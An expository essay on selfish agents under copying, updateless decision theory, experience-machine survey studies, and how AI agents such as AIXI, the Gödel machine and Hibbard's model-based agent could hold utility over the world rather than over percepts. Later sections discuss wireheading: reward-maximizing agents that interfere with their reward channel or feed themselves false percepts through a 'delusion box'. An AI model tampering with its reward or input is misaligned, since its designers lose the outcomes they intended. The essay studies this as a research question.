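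Suppose your utility function is perception-determined and, before the split, you think you are equally likely to become either copy. If the chooser keeps the pleasure, you expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 units. If it gives the pleasure away, you expect 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit, so you want it to be generous. After the split, the chooser compares 1 unit in its own future with none, and keeps the pleasure. You could foresee this, so you would want to change your values or decision rule before being copied. This means you are not reflectively consistent, because a reflectively consistent agent has no such wish to change itself.

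The agent with a fixed description of itself has no such conflict. If both copies fit the description and count equally, the agent wants the chooser to give the pleasure away, and it still wants this after the split. If only the original fits the description, the agent always wants the original to get the pleasure, whichever copy is choosing.

The agent with changing values again has different preferences before and after the split. At first it cares about both copies, because they have made all the same observations, and it favors giving the pleasure away. Once the chooser sees something the other copy doesn't, such as a different room, it stops caring about the other copy and keeps the pleasure.

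Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, also found that agents' attitudes to each other affect their choices. He shows that selfish and altruistic agents can reach different decisions in puzzles where they are uncertain about their own place in the world.

### Paying after losing the toss

Dai used a different test of reflective consistency, called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After the coin lands tails, paying loses you $10 and gains you nothing.

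Dai thinks that the perception-determined agent would refuse to pay because it now considers only futures that follow tails, and that the agent with changing values would refuse because it no longer cares about the version of itself that saw heads. Before the toss, both would want to become agents that pay.

Dai's second design is based on his updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best policy from its original standpoint and doesn't revise it after an observation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the idea with the phrase "You're all your copies at once". In counterfactual mugging, the agent gives heads and tails equal weight even after seeing tails, so it pays.

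Whether AIXI would refuse is less clear. One commenter on Dai's post argued that it would, using a simplified version with just two hypotheses, one for each side of the coin. After tails, this version gives the tails hypothesis a probability of 1 and keeps its money. Another commenter objected that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict percepts, so it isn't obvious how to explain the rules of the game to it. Some programs consistent with tails might even predict that paying will be rewarded.

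The simplified agent refuses partly because its utility depends on percepts and partly because of how it updates. If it cared only about the balance on its screen but could commit to a policy before the toss, it would commit to paying. In the copying case, it could commit to giving the pleasure away. A perception-determined utility function causes a problem in these cases when the agent recalculates after the toss or the split and counts only the percepts it can still receive.

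### Which design fits people

Dai thinks his second design can't explain how human selfishness begins, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. He finds it plausible that people have one of the other two designs, or started with one of them and have since changed to the second.

A commenter replied that a pointer could replace the description. A computer file can contain an instruction to read whatever is stored at a certain position on the same machine. The instruction doesn't describe the data, and it refers to different data if someone moves it to another computer. Similarly, a brain could favor "the person this brain belongs to". This solves the problem about birth but not the one about copying. Each copy's pointer would refer to that copy, so the chooser would keep the pleasure unless the agent had replaced the pointer with a fixed description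 before the split.

Another commenter suggested that selfishness comes from evolution. If agents start with random preferences, those that put effort into their own survival tend to outlast the others, apart from a few small, unstable groups whose members help each other. Dai agreed that if people are selfish, evolution made them so, but he was asking how their brains implement selfishness, and all three designs could in principle have evolved.

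The answer would affect what people should do about their selfish values. An AI with changing values would judge by its current values and fix them in place. Dai points out that a person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to undo the change. Suppose the chooser in the copying case has values that change with its observations. If it fixes its present values, it keeps the 1 unit. If it returns to its values from just before the split, it gives the other copy 2 units. If it returns to its values from before its first observation, it is no longer selfish at all, and would give the 2 units to a stranger just as readily. Dai also considers keeping the inconsistent values, perhaps because people value a way of deciding that isn't too alien to them, and leaves the choice open.

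## Whether people care about more than their experience

Two of Dai's three designs for a selfish agent have world-determined utility functions, so which design fits people depends partly on whether people care about anything they will never perceive. Many ordinary preferences suggest that they do.

Suppose a man has had a close friend for forty years. In one world, she is fond of him. In another, she finds him tedious, but his aunt pays her to keep him company and she hides how she feels. His percepts are the same in both worlds, so a perception-determined utility function must give both worlds the same value, but most people in his position would prefer the first.

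Suppose a father asks his daughter to look after his orchard when he is dead, and she promises to do it. If his utility function is perception-determined, he can have a reason to want the promise, since he hears it, but he has no reason to want her to keep it. He should be just as pleased with a daughter who lies convincingly. Similarly, a woman with such a function who has paid for medicine for a village she will never hear from must be indifferent to whether it arrives or is stolen on the way.

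The two-pill case relied on a preference of this kind. Someone could object that people only think they have such preferences, because they can't picture the false friend without also picturing the day the man finds out. Philosophers have therefore looked for cases that force a choice between good experiences and something else, and since about 2010 they have also surveyed people about these cases.

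### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described the best-known case in 1974 and again in 1989. In the later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, you can enter a machine that gives you any experience you want, such as that of writing a great poem or of loving someone who loves you back. You would stay in it for the rest of your life and wouldn't remember entering. Everyone else could enter too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick thought that we would and should refuse to enter.

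Many philosophers took this to refute hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes for that person. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, give a simple version of the argument. If hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would enter the machine. They wouldn't, so hedonism is false. The first premise is doubtful, since reasonable people can turn down things that would be good for them. Weijers and Nicholls also give a better version, which infers an explanation from people's answers. With a further step that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, it runs as follows:

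1. By stipulation, life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. When asked to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to most people for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good in itself for the people who have it.
5. Therefore, how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels.

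The same argument applies to every theory of well-being on which only a person's mental states make her life go well or badly. Hedonism is the most famous of these mental-state theories.

### What people want and what is good for them

The first three steps are about what people want, and the last two are about what is good for them. Only the first three matter for whether people's utility functions are perception-determined, because a utility function represents a person's preferences, and she may prefer things that do her no good.

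A hedonist about well-being can therefore accept that people's utility functions are world-determined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hedonistic utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, would usually refuse to enter the experience machine, because outside it she could persuade other people to enter. Suppose a life contains 10 units of pleasure outside the machine and 100 inside, and she could persuade two people who would otherwise stay out. The three of them would have 120 units in total (100 + 10 + 10) if she entered, and 210 (10 + 100 + 100) if she stayed out and persuaded the other two.

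She stays out, although she thinks the machine would be better for her. She believes her well-being depends only on her own experience, but her utility function depends on the pleasures of two people floating in tanks, which she can't perceive. If utility and well-being were the same, a hedonist couldn't describe her choice as a sacrifice.

A man who wants nothing except pleasant experiences has a perception-determined utility function, but a critic of hedonism could still say that a life of pleasant delusions would be bad for him.

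Desire theories of well-being, which say that a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants, connect the two questions. Philosophers usually assume that the experience machine is no problem for these theories, because most people want contact with reality and wouldn't get it in the machine. Bramble (2016) questions this in *The Experience Machine*. One difficulty is that some people do want to enter. Desire theories imply that life in the machine would be good for them, which many people find hard to believe.

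### Replies from mental-state theorists

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. If so, people refuse the experience machine because of a motivational system directed at pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this assumes psychological hedonism, and that the refusals look like a counterexample to that theory because people turn down the more pleasant option. Silverstein's supporters would have to say that an unconscious desire for pleasure makes people consciously prefer the less pleasant option.

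The argument is more convincing as a claim about where the desire for reality comes from. A child who learns that false beliefs lead to nasty surprises might grow into an adult who wants the truth even when a falsehood could never hurt her. She still wants the truth, so this story is compatible with step 3. But it threatens step 4, because it explains why people want contact with reality without assuming that such contact is good in itself.

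Some refusals may also have a simpler hedonistic motive. The thought of climbing into the tank is unpleasant now, and people often avoid brief unpleasantness even when they lose later benefits by doing so, as when they skip the dentist. Nozick asks his readers to disregard this distress, but they may not be able to.

Bramble worries that the machine might kill you, because it has to remove your memory of entering, and the consciousness that enjoys the experiences afterwards might not be yours. Christopher Belshaw raised a similar concern in 2014. Someone who knows he is nothing special would find it odd to rival Proust as a novelist, so the machine would have to alter his mind considerably to make this feel real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the thought experiment implicitly stipulates that you survive. That is a fair reading of the question, but if a respondent ignores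 the stipulation and refuses to enter because she expects to die, her refusal is not evidence that she values reality.

Roger Crisp, a prominent defender of hedonism, discussed a version in 2006 that avoids most of these problems. It compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes important discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. In the other, a person has the same experiences in an experience machine. No one has to decide whether to enter the machine, and neither life contains more pleasure. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the person, but most people seem to think that the real one is better.

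Hedonists have to explain this judgement away. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral views influence it, because the first life gives the world a novel and some discoveries while the second gives it nothing. A hedonist such as Crisp can also point out that people who value achievement for its own sake often end up with more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly. We would then expect this attitude to persist even in imaginary cases where it brings no extra pleasure.

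These replies are a good defense of hedonism about well-being, but they don't support the view that people's utility functions are perception-determined. If I prefer the first life because it gives the world a novel, my preference is about the world, and I still value achievement even if valuing it usually brings me pleasure.

Crisp's comparison is also a better test of perception-determination than Nozick's original case. Nozick's two options involve different percepts, so a perception-determined utility function could rank reality higher, for example by assigning a very low value to any percept sequence that includes stepping into a tank. Crisp's two lives have identical percepts, so such a function must rank them equally.

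A weakness of the comparison is what the literature calls the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is almost convinced that only experience matters, but gives a probability $p$ to the view that contact with reality is worth $r$ units of pleasure. If the two lives feel the same, she should choose the real one for any $p$ above zero, since it costs her nothing. If the machine offers $d$ extra units, she should enter when

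$$d > p\,r.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $r = 50$, half a unit of pleasure is enough to change her mind. A choice between lives that feel the same can therefore reveal a preference for reality, but not its strength. Measuring that requires offering people something in exchange for reality.

### People who are already in the machine

Experiments on Nozick's case have mostly tested whether the refusals could instead come from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. Most people who read about the machine believe they live in reality, so refusing to enter also means keeping the life they have.

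In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the starting point by asking American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and to choose whether to stay or leave. He used three versions, with 24 students each. One said the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, another said the student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and the third didn't describe the real life. In the prison version 87% chose to stay in the machine, and in the Monaco version 50% did.

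The Monaco result is more surprising. People who value reality and people who value pleasure would both seem to have reason to leave for Monaco, yet half of the students stayed. Status quo bias would explain this, but with only 24 students, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

Leaving the machine would also have meant losing every relationship the students could remember. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and also criticized the small groups and the lack of information about the procedure. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, reports that Smith's experiments supported the objection and that the loss of relationships may have made the bias look considerably larger than it was. Smith also surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries. In a version that stressed having to start a new life in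 reality, 71% gave the answer that 59% of De Brigard's students had given to a similar version. Weijers takes this as some evidence that students' responses aren't unusual.

Weijers pointed out a further problem with De Brigard's design. It reverses status quo bias instead of removing it, so the bias now favors the machine. De Brigard still defends the bias explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

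Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year classes in marketing and philosophy, giving each student one of seven versions. Of the 79 students who answered Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. About a third of these gave reasons that conflicted with the description, for example that the machine might break down.

His least biased version is about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life. The students had to say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of 77 students, 54.5% recommended the machine.

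The share who favored the machine therefore rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the one about Boris. Weijers (2018) divides this increase into three parts in later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Removing distracting details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last part isolates the effect of the status quo, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce people's attachment to the lives they have. An earlier survey also found a gap of about 12 points, with 75 of 124 students recommending the machine when the stranger's past was split equally and 45 of 93 when it was not.

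So status quo bias is probably real, but it explains only some of the refusals. Weijers concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. The remaining 45% are important to the question of what people want, because they thought Boris should give up a far more enjoyable life to live in reality. Boris had no status quo, so status quo bias can't easily explain their answers.

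### Lives that are equally happy

The 54.5% who recommended the machine may have valued reality too. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone can think contact with reality is good in itself but that a large amount of pleasure is worth more. This would also explain why more of De Brigard's students preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

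Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. He recruited 81 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 73 of them (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. Indifferent people should have picked each option about equally often, so even if all eight people who picked the machine were indifferent, only about eight of the 73 who picked reality would be too. The total would be about 16 of 81, or 20%. Participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that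 it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself.

Rowland's argument doesn't fully deal with the freebie problem, because people who are *almost* indifferent would all choose reality. His study is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but weak evidence about how much. It also compares lives that are equally happy, not lives with identical percepts, so a perception-determined utility function that values something other than happiness could in principle account for the answers, though most participants didn't explain them that way.

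Weijers's and Rowland's results are compatible if many people value both pleasure and reality. Nearly everyone chooses reality when pleasure is equal, but opinion is divided when the machine offers much more pleasure.

### Pills, families and pure pleasure

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted an "experience pill". One reason may be that swallowing a pill is more familiar and less invasive than floating in a tank. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it still sees her real friends and does her real job, only more cheerfully. People who value contact with reality can therefore accept the pill and still refuse the machine, so the result doesn't show that bias explains their refusal.

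Weijers presented two more surveys in 2018. In a tidied-up version of Nozick's case, in which participants chose for themselves and the machine was guaranteed to work, 42% of 140 Americans recruited online said they should accept. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines. Participants would never have contact with the real people again, in reality or in the machine, but the machine would provide enhanced versions of them. In this survey, 68% accepted.

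Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. This suggests that much of what people want from reality is the company of particular people. The survey doesn't show whether they want these people or the experience of being with them. The machine offers the same imitations in both versions, but staying out is much lonelier in the second, which gives even someone who cares only about her own experience a reason to enter.

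Weijers also looked for traits that predict who accepts. In the first survey, participants were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed in the past week, or scored high on closed-mindedness. He tested many traits without correcting for their number, and these three didn't stand out in the second survey, so their links to acceptance may be due to chance.

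Kimberly Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a machine that provides only pleasure, like a permanent heroin high, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% said that a future in which every sentient being is connected to such a machine would be good and worth achieving. This is evidence against the view that people want only pleasure. It is weaker evidence that they care about more than experience, because someone who loves varied and interesting experiences would also dislike this future, even if she didn't care whether those experiences were real.

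Trained philosophers don't seem to be much better at these questions. In Löhr's *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (2018), philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the case. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople rejected part of the story or added something to it. Some philosophers answered that they couldn't leave a husband or son behind, although the story was meant to exclude such obligations. This doesn't answer the question about well-being, but it is quite informative about a utility function because it shows a preference about other people.

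### Truth and belief in someone else's life

Economists usually infer what people want from their choices. This is hard to do when asking whether people care about things they don't know, because someone who chooses a real friend over a false one then knows which she has. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino and Bolte avoid this problem by having participants choose for someone else, so the chooser can know the truth while the other person believes something different.

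In this experiment, 42% of participants treated the other person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 22% treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29% gave weight to both. So 71% gave some weight to how things really were, and 51% gave some weight to beliefs. The average participant also valued accurate beliefs.

This design separates facts from beliefs more cleanly than any version of the machine, and its results suggest that people differ considerably. But it measures what people think is good for someone else. A participant might respect another person's wish for a faithful husband while caring only whether her own husband seems faithful.

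### Happiness as a guide to choice

If people cared only about how happy they would be, they would always choose the option they expected to make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They gave respondents pairs of options, such as a well-paid job that leaves less time for sleep and a worse-paid one that leaves more, and asked which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

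The two answers agreed about 83% of the time, so expected happiness is a good guide to choice. But the exceptions followed a pattern. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to explain what they would choose, even after the researchers controlled for expected happiness.

Some of these further aims, such as a sense of purpose, are also a person's own mental states, while others, such as their family's happiness, are not. So evidence that people want more than happiness does not necessarily show that they want more than experience.

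Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, studied this wider range of mental states. Participants divided money between themselves and a partner and reported the feelings they expected from each division, such as guilt and satisfaction with the money. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each feeling. Adding other feelings to happiness and satisfaction improved the predictions of people's choices.

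Their study also shows why choices can be a misleading guide to what people want. In their example, Norma splits money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty about keeping it all. She wishes someone else would make the decision and give her everything. But if she could choose to let a third party do that, she would feel responsible for that choice too, so she would still split the money. In the experiment, participants expected to be better off with a given division when a computer imposed it than when they chose it themselves, and the difference was greater for more unequal divisions.

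The difficulty can be stated in general terms. Let $U(X, x)$ be the utility of choosing option $x$ from the set of options $X$. For any function $V$, a person whose utility is

$$U(X, x) + V(X)$$

makes exactly the same choices, because $V(X)$ is the same for every option in the set. Her choices therefore can't show whether she is better off with one set of options than with another.

The same may be true of the experience machine. A woman might refuse to enter because choosing it would feel like deserting her family, although she would be content if someone had connected her without asking. Her refusal would then come from how the choice feels, which a perception-determined utility function could represent.

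### Gifts that change nothing

People who give to charity might want to help, or they might want the good feeling that comes from giving, which economists call warm glow. Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman tried to isolate this feeling in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008). Each participant received some money and could donate part of it to a charity. The experimenters kept the charity's total fixed by reducing their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave. About 57% of participants still gave something, and the average gift was 20% of the money they had received.

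Someone who cared only about the charity's income had no reason to give, so the result suggests that many people value giving itself, or how it makes them feel. Unlike most experiments on the machine, this one involved real money.

A perception-determined utility function can represent a desire for warm glow. A history-based one can also represent the wish to be someone who gives, whether or not giving feels good. Some participants may also have given because their gifts saved the experimenters money, out of habit, or because they hadn't fully understood the rules.

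The experiment doesn't show that ordinary donors care only about warm glow, because it removed the charity's benefit to see what was left. The feeling may itself depend on a concern for the world, as Lincoln's peace of mind may have depended on his concern for the piglets. If people didn't care whether charities help anyone, it would be hard to explain why giving to them feels good.

### Utility from anticipation

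Economists also have formal models in which people care about their feelings. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed an influential one in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001). In standard applications of expected utility theory, outcomes are things like money or health. Caplin and Leahy instead apply the theory to lotteries over psychological states, including the hope or anxiety people feel before they know what will happen.

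Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of carrying a gene for an untreatable disease, and a free test would tell her for certain. Since the result can't change her treatment, a utility function that depends only on her health gives her no reason either to take the test or to avoid it. Now let her anxiety be $a(p)$ when she thinks the probability of disease is $p$. Without the test, her anxiety is $a(0.2)$. If she takes it, her expected anxiety is

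$$0.2 \times a(1) + 0.8 \times a(0).$$

If $a(p) = \sqrt{p}$, even a small risk worries her. Her anxiety is about 0.45 without the test and 0.2 on average with it, so she takes the test. If $a(p) = p^2$, small risks hardly bother her. Her anxiety is then 0.04 without the test and 0.2 on average with it, so she prefers not to take it.

Her preferences over health lotteries violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition because anxiety isn't proportional to probability, but those over lotteries of psychological states can still satisfy it. She and the woman who cares about receiving letters from her brother both show how much depends on what one counts as an outcome.

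Anticipation can also make people change their minds. Suppose a man would get 5 units of pleasure from looking forward to a parachute jump and lose 2 from the jump itself. When he books it, the plan is worth 3. On the morning of the jump, the anticipation is over and only the loss of 2 remains, so he cancels. If he can predict this, he won't be able to look forward to the jump.

Such models fit some real behavior. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-Dependent Preferences*, mentions that patients at risk of disease often avoid testing, and suggests this may be because beliefs directly affect well-being. But he notes that existing theories have trouble identifying people's beliefs and preferences at the same time. For example, a patient may avoid a test because she is afraid of the result, or because she is convinced she is healthy.

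### A mixture, and the limits of hypothetical choices

The evidence favors a mixture for most people. They avoid bad news, give money for the feeling of giving, and usually choose what they expect to make them happy. But most also give some weight to whether a life is real or a belief true, and many would give up a good deal of pleasure for it. A simple way to write such a utility function is

$$U(w) = F(w) + R(w),$$

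where $F$ depends on the person's feelings in the world $w$ and $R$ depends on facts that she may never perceive.

A function of this kind is world-determined, however large $F$ is. Evidence that people care about their feelings is therefore compatible with both views, but a single genuine preference about something a person doesn't perceive rules out a perception-determined function for that person. $R$ may be zero for the 22% of participants in Arrieta Zefferino's experiment who looked only at beliefs.

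No choice experiment can completely settle whether people care about more than their experience, because a perception-determined utility function could assign a high value to the experience of choosing, as in the two-pill case. Real decisions such as writing a will are also inconclusive, since a will benefits others after the writer's death but also gives the writer peace of mind. But the function would have to assign value to signing the will and none to the heirs receiving the money, which is a strange account of why people write wills.

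Smith argued that a person answering a survey about an imaginary case can't put herself in the state of mind of someone who really faces a decision about the rest of her life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm respondent may judge more rationally, and that philosophers of well-being aren't trying to predict what people would do under strong emotion. This reply works for questions about what is good for people, but it is less convincing for questions about what they want, because what they would really do is part of the evidence for that.

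People's stated principles aren't a reliable substitute. Weijers has found that people answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never experience in any way can make their lives go better or worse. They then often contradict themselves when he asks whether an insult behind their back that they never find out about makes their lives go worse.

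## Utility functions over the world and what they cost

If a man prefers a real friend to a paid one, a model of his preferences needs a utility function that takes facts about the world as input. An agent with such a function must be able to recognise a friend in every hypothesis it considers. This is difficult when the hypotheses are the programs in a universal prior, because those programs share no common structure.

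### Diamonds in every hypothesis

Suppose a designer wants a machine to maximise the number of diamonds. A diamond is a crystal in which each carbon atom is bonded to four others. If a hypothesis lists every atom with its element and position, a short routine can count the diamonds. A more accurate hypothesis might list only protons, neutrons and electrons. The routine then finds no carbon and returns zero until someone adds a rule that identifies nuclei with six protons as carbon. A hypothesis based on quantum fields may contain no list of particles at all.

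The routine can also fail without anyone noticing. It might find the pattern it looks for in a program where the same data represent something else, such as the weather, and the agent would then confidently pursue the wrong thing.

### The Gödel machine

The commenter who complained in 2009 that theorems about AI assume perception-determined utility functions gave the Gödel machine as an exception. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes it as a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Its utility function has the form $u(s, Env)$, where $s$ is the state of the machine, including its memory and latest inputs, and $Env$ is the state of the environment. The commenter was therefore right that the function's domain includes the state of the environment as well as the machine's perceptions.

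However, the paper's typical utility function is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right],$$

where $r(\tau)$ is a reward that arrives as an input and $\mu$ describes how the environment behaves. The state of the environment matters here only because it helps to predict rewards. A Gödel machine with this function has the same reason as AIXI to interfere with its reward channel.

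The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, software, rewards, environment and utility function. For example, one axiom might be that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A proof searcher then looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than not switching. If it finds both, the machine switches.

Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, such a switch has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This is because not switching means continuing to search and adopting any better program found later, so the machine has already compared the switch with those possibilities.

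This argument works for any utility function expressible in the machine's formal language, including the number of people in a distant village. But the designer must supply axioms that say which states of the environment contain people and how the machine's outputs affect them. The machine can turn the contents of its own memory into new theorems, but it can't do the same directly with the state of the village. These axioms can be consistent but false, in which case the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the searcher will find any improvement.

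### Utility over programs

Mennen's 2012 variant of AIXI applies the utility function to the hypotheses themselves. An environment program $q$ and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so the utility function can take this pair as input. The probability $\xi$ in AIXI's rule is already a sum over programs. Mennen moves the utility inside that sum, so that the action in cycle $k$ is

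$$\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\ \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}} U(q,y_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum runs over the programs that respond to the actions $y_{1:m}$ with the percepts $x_{1:m}$, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. AIXI is the special case in which $U$ adds up the rewards in the program's output. With other choices of $U$, percepts may matter only as evidence about which program is running, in which case a faked percept has no value in itself.

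This rule can express the concern for the flooded village that de Blanc's notation could not, because a program that simulates the lamp and the village is now a separate hypothesis from one that simulates only the lamp. But the two programs predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change the odds between them. If the program with the village is 20 bits longer, its weight will always be about a millionth of the other's. The agent would then avoid the flood only if that meant giving up less than about a millionth of the village's value.

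For an agent that lives forever, Mennen assumes that $U$ is bounded and continuous in the actions. Continuity means that if successive action sequences agree with some sequence $y$ for longer and longer, their utilities in each program approach that of $y$. An optimal policy then exists, and an agent that follows the rule achieves that policy's expected utility. Without continuity, the agent can choose a small $\varepsilon$ at the start, pick a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, and stick to it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent whose button gives utility $1 - 1/t$ when pressed in cycle $t$ could commit to pressing it in cycle 200.

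Wyeth and Hutter write that their framework subsumes the proposals of Mennen and Hibbard. If the prior is fixed, converting the utility over programs into one over histories preserves every policy's expected utility. But their existence theorem requires the converted function to be continuous, and it may not be. Suppose that in one program the lamp stays dark forever and the village is deserted, which has utility 0. In each of infinitely many others, the lamp turns green after some number of dark cycles and the village is inhabited, which has utility 1. The agent's actions make no difference, so Mennen's condition holds. But the converted function is discontinuous, because endless darkness has utility 0, while a green lamp could still bring the utility to 1 however long the darkness has lasted.

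Dai's updateless decision theory also uses a utility function over what happens as world programs run. Percepts would be an awkward input, because a program may contain several copies of the agent that receive different percepts. Dai offered the theory as a decision rule, not as a theorem about how well an agent will do. In both proposals, someone has to supply a function that finds the village in each program.

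### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard's agent learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model's internal states. The designer doesn't know in advance what this model will look like, so the utility function starts out as a set of descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph. An algorithm later matches these descriptions to structures in the model. Hibbard assumes such algorithms exist but doesn't describe them.

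Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If the environment is fully known, as in chess, the designer can write the utility function in terms of a complete model. If nothing is known about it, model-based utility is impossible. The physical world is in between, because designers know that it contains people and buildings but can't write down a complete model. The approach therefore doesn't work in every environment. If no structure in the agent's model fits a description, or several do, the agent may fail or may have to keep exploring.

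In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has three variables that are each true or false. The agent can see two of them and gets a utility of 1 in each cycle that it correctly guesses the third. It also has a delusion box, which can replace what it sees with values it chooses. The third variable equals the value that one of the visible variables had a cycle earlier, so an agent that keeps watching always guesses correctly. But in every cycle there is a 1% chance that this visible variable departs from its usual pattern. After one cycle of self-delusion, the agent's next guess is 99% reliable, and if it keeps deluding itself, its accuracy falls towards 50%. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will not use the box.

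Hibbard takes the example to show that such agents generally avoid self-delusion because they need accurate estimates to maximise utility. That is too strong, because the agent in the example gets its utility by guessing. An agent that wants John Smith to be healthy gains nothing from knowing whether he is unless it can act on the information. Hibbard himself notes that in a deterministic environment an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

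*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides a state into an inner part and the distortion that the agent applies to its own input. If utility depends only on the inner part, the agent has no incentive to delude itself by distorting its input. The paper adds that Hibbard considers his own utility functions different in spirit from the paper's inner-state functions.

### When the old terms disappear

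De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens when an agent replaces the model in which its goal was written. He called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and things a model contains. In his example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be able to evaluate its goal.

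He noted that a utility function over percepts avoids the crisis, because the possible percept sequences stay the same when the model changes. But he found this unsatisfactory, since designers care about an agent's effects on the world and a reward is only a proxy for those effects.

De Blanc's method translates states of the new model into states of the old one. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one and $U$ a utility function on the states of $O_0$. A map $\phi$ gives, for each state of $O_1$, a probability distribution over the states of $O_0$. The utility of a new state is the average of $U$ under this distribution. A second map, which de Blanc calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, translates in the other direction.

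Good maps should let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates its state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. Let $T_i^x$ be the matrix of transition probabilities in model $i$ for action $x$, and $A_i$ the matrix of probabilities for what the agent's sensors report in each state. The maps should minimise

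$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, added up over the columns. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two sensor terms that makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

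De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A program that repeatedly improved random starting maps found several local optima, and the best map $\phi$ from ten runs translates the locations as follows:

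| New location | Old location (probability) |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First (1) |
| Second | Second (1) |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third (1) |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth (1) |

The old goal gave utility 1 to the fourth location only, so the utilities of the five new locations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should go to the right end, as one would expect.

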